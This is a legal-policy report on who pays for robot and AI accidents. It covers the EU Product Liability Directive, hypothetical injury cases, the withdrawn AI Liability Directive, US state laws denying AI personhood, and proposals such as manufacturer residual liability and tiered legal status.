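Member states must put the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the EU market from that day. Robots already on the market generally stay under the old rules unless a later change is large enough to make them new products, so for several years two identical robots could come under different laws.

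Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled the final vote on its new product liability law for October 8, 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The governing coalition announced in a press release that the law had passed that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law covers apps, software and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

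France often adopts EU rules through bills that cover many subjects. One such bill, which includes consumer law, was still in progress in November 2026, according to Vie publique's file on the *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*. If the product liability rules depend on a bill at that stage, France will probably miss the deadline.

If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, victims there are at a disadvantage, because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the government may owe compensation for its delay. But a judge cannot use interpretation to add a presumption that contradicts the national statute.

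### A guest, an update and an ignored warning

Suppose Lena buys a household robot in Germany in 2027. Its manufacturer is in South Korea and its importer in the Netherlands. In 2028 the manufacturer sends an update that changes how the robot estimates distances. A message in the app tells Lena to keep people away from the robot's arm until she has run a ten-minute calibration. She dismisses it. A week later the arm swings into her guest, Tom, and breaks his wrist and phone. His losses come to 12,000 euros, including an award for pain.

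Tom did not buy the robot, but the Directive protects anyone injured by a defective product. He can sue the Korean manufacturer or the Dutch importer, and would probably choose the importer because a company within the EU is easier to sue. Neither can defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when Lena bought it, because the manufacturer's own update made it dangerous.

Tom could make his claim plausible with his medical records, Lena's account and the date of the update. He could then ask for the robot's logs and the manufacturer's test results. If the importer had these and refused to disclose them, the court would presume a defect. It might do so anyway, because an arm that hits a seated guest looks like an obvious malfunction. A broken wrist is a typical result of such a defect, so the court would presume causation too.

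The manufacturer's best defense is the warning. Courts consider instructions when they assess a product's safety, so the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe for anyone who followed them. But Tom never saw the message, and the manufacturer could have locked the arm until Lena completed the calibration. Because people often dismiss messages in apps, a court would have good reason to find that a robot that keeps moving after its owner taps "later" is less safe than the public can expect.

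If the robot was defective, Lena's carelessness does not reduce what Tom receives. Under Article 13, a company remains fully liable to the victim even when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. The importer pays 12,000 euros, and national law may then allow it to recover part of this from Lena. If a court considered her 30 percent responsible, she or her insurer would owe 3,600 euros.

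The result would have been different if the arm had hit Lena, because the Directive allows a court to reduce an award for the injured person's own fault. With the same losses and the same 30 percent, she would receive 8,400 euros. If it had hit her child, the child would be in a better position, because Article 13 mentions the fault of people for whom the victim is responsible, and a child is not responsible for a parent. In Chaozhou, by contrast, the guardian's carelessness cost an injured child's family half the claim, although that case was against a restaurant and not a manufacturer.

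Tom, the guest, would have a harder case if hackers found a new way to take over the robot and Lena, its owner, never installed the fix the manufacturer offered. According to the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it had no control over the installation. If the robot had no other defect, Tom would have to claim against Lena under ordinary fault law, which the EU has left almost unchanged.

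### The AI Liability Directive and careless operators

The AI Liability Directive, the second directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts hearing fault claims order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a victim had proved the defendant's fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused the AI's behavior. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026), the withdrawal became formal on October 6, 2025, and EU law has no general liability regime for AI.

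Civil society groups objected to the withdrawal. The *AILD withdrawal Joint Open Letter* (2025), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that most people would find it very difficult or impossible to prove that an AI system's faulty behavior had harmed them. The groups asked the Commission to start work on new rules at once.

The loss matters less for robots than it might seem, because someone injured by a defective robot can use the product rules. It matters more when the robot worked properly and the operator was careless. The courier with the broken ankle may suspect that the warehouse company gave one employee too many robots to watch. To prove it, he needs the company's staffing records and alert logs. The product liability Directive gives him no right to demand them for a claim against the company as operator, so he depends on his country's procedural law.

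The withdrawn proposal would have helped Tom only partly. In most cases he would still have had to prove that the company was careless, which is usually the hardest step. The right to disclosure covered only high-risk systems, and many warehouse robots would not have qualified. The proposal would rarely have helped him against Lena either, because the presumption applied to private users only in narrow circumstances, such as when they had materially interfered with how the system operated.

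Without EU rules on fault, the same accident can have different legal results in different member states. German law usually requires the victim to prove that the person running the machine was careless, while French law makes whoever has control of a thing liable for the harm it does, without proof of fault. Tom would have to show in Berlin that a reasonable owner would have read the message, but in Paris he could claim from Lena just because she had control of the robot. Parliament's 2020 proposal would have brought part of the EU closer to the French position, at least for operators of high-risk systems.

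### Manufacturer residual liability

When a robot had no defect and nobody was careless, the victim has no claim under the Directive or fault law, and gets no compensation unless national law makes the operator strictly liable. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022) propose a rule of "manufacturer residual liability" for robots that people still help to operate. Under this rule, a careless operator pays for the accident and a careless victim bears the loss. If both took proper care, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective.

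*Liability for Robots*, their earlier working paper, starts from fault law instead of product liability because they doubt that robots are still tools. The table compares their rule with European law after December 9, 2026.

| Situation | EU product rules and ordinary fault law | Manufacturer residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| Defective robot, nobody careless | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| No defect, nobody careless | Victim | Manufacturer |
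| No defect, careless operator | Operator | Operator |
| Defective robot, careless operator | Manufacturer or operator, as the victim chooses | Operator |
| No defect, only the victim careless | Victim | Victim |

The rule gives each party a reason to be careful. Operators and victims can avoid the loss by taking proper care. The manufacturer then expects to bear the cost of accidents that happen despite that care, and can reduce it only by making safer robots.

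Manufacturer liability can make safer robots cheaper to buy than more dangerous ones. Suppose one model costs 10,000 euros to make and causes an average of 3,000 euros of harm over its life even when everyone is careful. A safer model costs 11,000 euros to make and causes 1,000 euros of harm. If victims bear these losses, the first model is cheaper to buy. If manufacturers bear them and include them in their prices, the first must sell for at least 13,000 euros and the second for at least 12,000. Guerra and colleagues expect the safer robot to drive the other out of the market. Because prices would include the harm that careful use still causes, buyers would also have less reason to use more robots than the work justifies.

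This would solve the courier's problem when nobody had been at fault, and it would remove the need to decide whether a learned behavior was a defect. Its weakness is in the fourth row of the table, where the manufacturer of a defective robot escapes liability because the operator was careless. In Guerra and colleagues' model this should seldom happen, because the threat of liability makes operators careful. But the research on supervision suggests that people miss a machine's errors even when they are trying hard, and a manufacturer with good logs could search them for any lapse by the operator. The rule could therefore write the moral crumple zone into law, leaving the operator to take the blame for the robot's defect.

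Who pays for an accident depends largely on what a court counts as proper care. If the court considers a supervisor of twenty robots careless whenever she misses a danger visible on one of her screens, her employer will pay for most accidents and the manufacturer for few. If the court expects only what an attentive person could manage with twenty robots, she will usually have done enough. The court would then have to decide whether her employer was careless to give her that many, and if it was not, the manufacturer would pay.

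## American state laws that deny AI legal personhood

The European Union decided not to create electronic persons. Four American states have gone further and passed laws that deny AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. No American robot was a legal person before these laws, so a ban alone changes little for someone a robot injures. A law that also specifies who must pay would matter more to that person, but only two of the bills discussed here, in Ohio and Missouri, try to do that.

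### What passed and what stalled

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but FastDemocracy's legislative tracker page *HB 849* reports that it passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, and became law on April 28, 2026. Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2 in March and a Senate committee in April. The last step recorded in PRIA's *HB 3546* put it on the list for a Senate floor vote on April 21, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it went no further.

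| Measure | What it covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Status only | Enacted |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Status only | Enacted |
| Utah, 2024 | Status only | Enacted |
| Tennessee SB 837 and HB 849 | Status only | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Status only | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| Missouri HB 1746 and HB 1769 | Status and liability | Two House committees approved it, no floor vote |
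| Ohio HB 469 | Status and liability | Three hearings in late 2025, no committee vote by August 2026 |
| Washington HB 2029 | Status only | No action in the year after its introduction in February 2025 |
| South Carolina H. 3796 | Status only | No action in the year after its introduction in January 2025 |

Missouri's bill died when the legislature adjourned, according to the tracker UNGOVR. Ohio's will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends in December 2026.

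### Laws that only deny the status

Idaho's statute forbids granting personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Oklahoma's bill had nearly the same list and, according to BillTrack50, would not have changed the status of existing companies and municipalities. Washington State's *House Bill 2029* (2025) lists eleven categories, including weather, land and plants.

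AI was not always the main target of these bills. Rost reports that Hunter Abell, who sponsored Washington's bill, introduced it three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. The Washington and South Carolina bills, and a separate Missouri bill, copied their list and definitions from Utah's law.

Tennessee's law instead changes the definition of "person" used throughout the state's statutes to exclude artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine.

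If the courier had broken his ankle in a Tennessee warehouse, this law would not affect his claim. He could not have sued the robot before April 2026 either, and he can still sue the employee, her employer and the manufacturer as before. The law only prevents later changes that might have happened, such as a court deciding that an advanced robot counted as a person. This is a modest protection for victims, since a robot with little money could not have paid them much compensation.

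### Bills that specify who pays

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. The most important clause for an injured person would make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system causes, whether they used it properly or misused it.

Read literally, this is strict liability. The courier could recover even if the employee was alert, the sensor worked and nobody could have foreseen the accident, whereas negligence law would give him nothing. But the next section of the bill provides that poor supervision "may constitute negligence," and an owner's negligence would hardly matter if the owner had to pay anyway. A judge could conclude that the first clause only rules out blaming the robot, and still require the courier to prove that someone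 was careless. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a guide for legislators, describes the bill as holding users liable for harm but does not address whether they must be at fault.

The definitions add to the confusion. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys, operates or exercises authority over the system. This includes both the warehouse company and the developer, although another clause ties developers' liability to defects and negligence. The employee at the desk arguably "directed" the robot as its user. Read literally, the bill would make her personally liable for an accident she could not have prevented. It could therefore make it easier to blame workers for accidents, although it is meant to stop companies from blaming machines.

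Owners and developers would also have to notify "the relevant authorities" promptly after a death, a serious injury or major property damage. Victims of robot accidents in China lack an official account of what happened, and this duty could produce one. But the bill doesn't name the authorities or set a penalty for failing to notify them. Strohacker points out that the bill also defines "emergent properties" (behavior that nobody specifically programmed) but never uses the term.

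The committee version of the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* closely followed Ohio's text but added a protection for companies. A company would count as having exercised proper oversight if it followed standards based on the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It would then face no criminal liability or punitive damages, even for gross negligence. In the Florida case against Tesla, punitive damages were $200 million of the roughly $243 million award. The NIST framework is a general guide to managing risk and does not limit how many robots one person may watch, so a warehouse could follow it and still have one worker watch twenty robots.

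Bills that regulate companies are more likely to meet federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. HPPR reports that the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome." The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Cody Maynard, believed his proposals were safe because none of them regulated how businesses use AI, an argument that would not apply to Ohio's bill.

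### The sponsors' reasons

Maynard's main concern was liability. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he calls AI a man-made tool that should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and says he wanted to act early so that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI." He also mentions people trying to marry AI companions.

Michele Reneau, the House sponsor in Tennessee, made a similar case in *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons* on her website, electmichele. She wrote that a machine "cannot be jailed" and "cannot stand trial," and that if the statutes did not address whether AI was a person, courts would decide the question instead of elected representatives. Her party's announcement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House GOP, 2026), cited companies that had appointed AI chief executives, candidates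 who tried to run AI systems for public office, and suicides among people attached to chatbots. The Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted to distinguish machines from "God-created life."

The law professors Michael Froomkin and Sital Kalantry told SAN that making AI a legal person could let the people who build it escape responsibility. They are right, but nobody has given AI that status, so a robot is still its company's equipment. A company might still argue that its robot acted so independently that the harm was not the company's doing, and a law that only denies personhood does not rule out that argument. California's AB 316 addresses it more directly, without needing to mention personhood, by barring autonomy as a complete defense.

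Tennessee's law also does little about the examples its sponsors gave. Reneau wrote that it does not change corporate law, so a company can presumably still call a program its chief executive as long as humans hold the legal office. The law also does not restrict what a chatbot may tell a teenager. Froomkin thinks it would be more useful to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because different liability rules apply. There is much less uncertainty about a robot, which is plainly a product.

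### Deciding about consciousness by vote

Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review that legislatures are treating an unsettled scientific question as settled. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws and bills he examined expires or requires anyone to review new evidence.

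He would have added a ten-year limit to Oklahoma's bill, after which legislators would have to renew it. At the least, he wants a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, finds that the evidence has materially changed. He cites Britain's standing committee on animal sentience as a model, but that committee reports on whether government policy takes proper account of animal welfare and does not decide which animals are sentient.

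His objection is strong against Ohio's and Missouri's bills, which declare AI "nonsentient" and forbid anyone to consider it conscious. According to Rost, the Ohio sponsor defended this by arguing that humans have moral agency because they bear God's image. The declaration adds nothing to the rules on liability, since dogs are sentient and their owners still pay for bites.

Rost's argument is weaker against the laws that have been enacted. Companies and rivers became legal persons without having minds, so a legislature can deny AI that status without deciding whether it has a mind. Tennessee's original bill would also have excluded machines from the definition of "life," but the enacted version excludes them only from "person." Rost is also wrong that these laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. An expiry date would still be useful, because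 legislators rarely reconsider a law unless something forces them to.

Rost also fears an indirect effect on research. In 1996 Congress barred the federal public health agency from spending its budget on campaigning for gun control. Researchers could still legally study shootings, but their funding fell by 96 percent. The comparison is weak, because that law restricted an agency's spending and the AI laws do not.

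The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that the law violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending when Rost wrote.

### A company run by software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can already gain most of the powers of a legal person through ordinary company law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business:

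1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which means its owner.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, its internal rules, that commits it to act as a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and some money to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, leaving the LLC with no members.

Only the LLC is a legal person, but because it must carry out the program's decisions, the program can in effect buy robots, sign contracts and bring lawsuits. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes.

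If Bayern is right, laws that only deny personhood to AI do not cover this arrangement, because the legal person is a company. Oklahoma's bill would even have protected it by leaving the legal status of companies unchanged.

Ohio's bill comes closer to preventing a founder from putting an LLC under a program's control. It would void the appointment of an AI system as a manager or to any "similar role," and a judge could decide that the program had such a role. But the founder could form the LLC in another state, and that state's law would normally govern the LLC's internal affairs. Even under Ohio's bill, responsibility could fall on the LLC instead of a human, because the definitions of "person" and "owner" both include companies.

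If an LLC of this kind owns only $5,000 and a delivery robot, someone the robot badly injures can sue the LLC but will collect very little, as with an underfunded electronic person. Ohio's bill would let the victim pursue a parent company or "key stakeholder" who had deliberately given the LLC too little money to pay damages, but a founder who had resigned could deny being either. Compulsory insurance would protect the victim better and would work whether a human or a program ran the company.

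### Between tool and person

The law professor Ignacio Cofone argued in *Servers and Waiters* (2018) that AI systems should be treated as falling on a continuum between tools and people. A court that followed this idea could apply product rules to a factory arm that repeats one routine. The court could ask whether a careful human worker would have acted as a warehouse robot did when choosing its own route. If not, it could make the company pay as it would for an employee's mistake.

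This would help the courier, because employer's liability currently requires a careless human. Tennessee's law would probably not prevent it, because the robot would not have to be made a legal person. The drawback is that nobody could be sure before a trial where a judge would place a particular robot, but insurers have to set premiums and manufacturers have to decide how much testing to pay for before an accident happens.

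Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose three fixed tiers instead. Assessors would rate each system as minimal, moderate or deep in computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking, and the pattern of ratings would determine its tier.

| Tier | Ratings | Examples | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | Moderate or deep on one or two dimensions, minimal on social relationships | Factory arms, diagnostic AI | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
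| Socially-Aware Interactors | At least three dimensions, including at least moderate social relationships | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care toward users, and limited protections for the robot |
| CPST-Integrated Agents | Deep on all four dimensions, with long-term goals of their own | Future general AI, autonomous city infrastructure | Qualified legal personhood |

Little would change for someone hurt by a factory arm, except that audits of the arm's software would be compulsory. The middle tier would change more, giving a companion robot protection against arbitrary deactivation and standing in disputes that affected its main relationships. Ning and Ding base this on concern for an elderly person who depends on the robot and would suffer if the manufacturer shut it down for business reasons, not on any claim that the robot has feelings.

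Lawmakers could protect that person more simply by giving her a right to continued service. Ning and Ding themselves propose minimum standards for continuity, and once those exist, rights for the robot add very little. Any protection against deactivation would also need a clear exception for emergencies, since a robot that has knocked its owner over must be easy to switch off.

The tests are far from usable. Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated the combined scores, that the boundaries between tiers need to be more precise, and that manufacturers would have a reason to understate how sociable their robots are. They would use independent audits to catch such understatement. They would also reassess a robot after a major software update, after a set period of use such as twelve months, or when users reported that their relationship with it had changed. A cleaning robot could therefore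 move up a tier because a lonely owner had grown attached to it. Its maker might then unknowingly owe that owner duties that it did not owe another buyer of the same model.

The ratings also leave some important machines without a tier. A driverless taxi would probably score at least moderately on computing, physical action and thinking, but minimally on social relationships. It would then score too high on one dimension too many to be a Confined Actor, and too low on social relationships for the middle tier. Ning and Ding accept that systems with little human contact, such as autonomous logistics networks, may need different definitions. But the omission suggests that their scheme measures attachment better than danger, since a taxi puts pedestrians at more risk than a companion robot does.

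The top tier would apply only to future systems. Ning and Ding compare its qualified personhood to a company's status, since a system could make binding agreements and be held responsible for its own actions. They do not specify how much money such a system would have to hold. If it held too little, a victim would be no better off than with the $5,000 LLC. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee would also have to change their laws before any system could have this status there.
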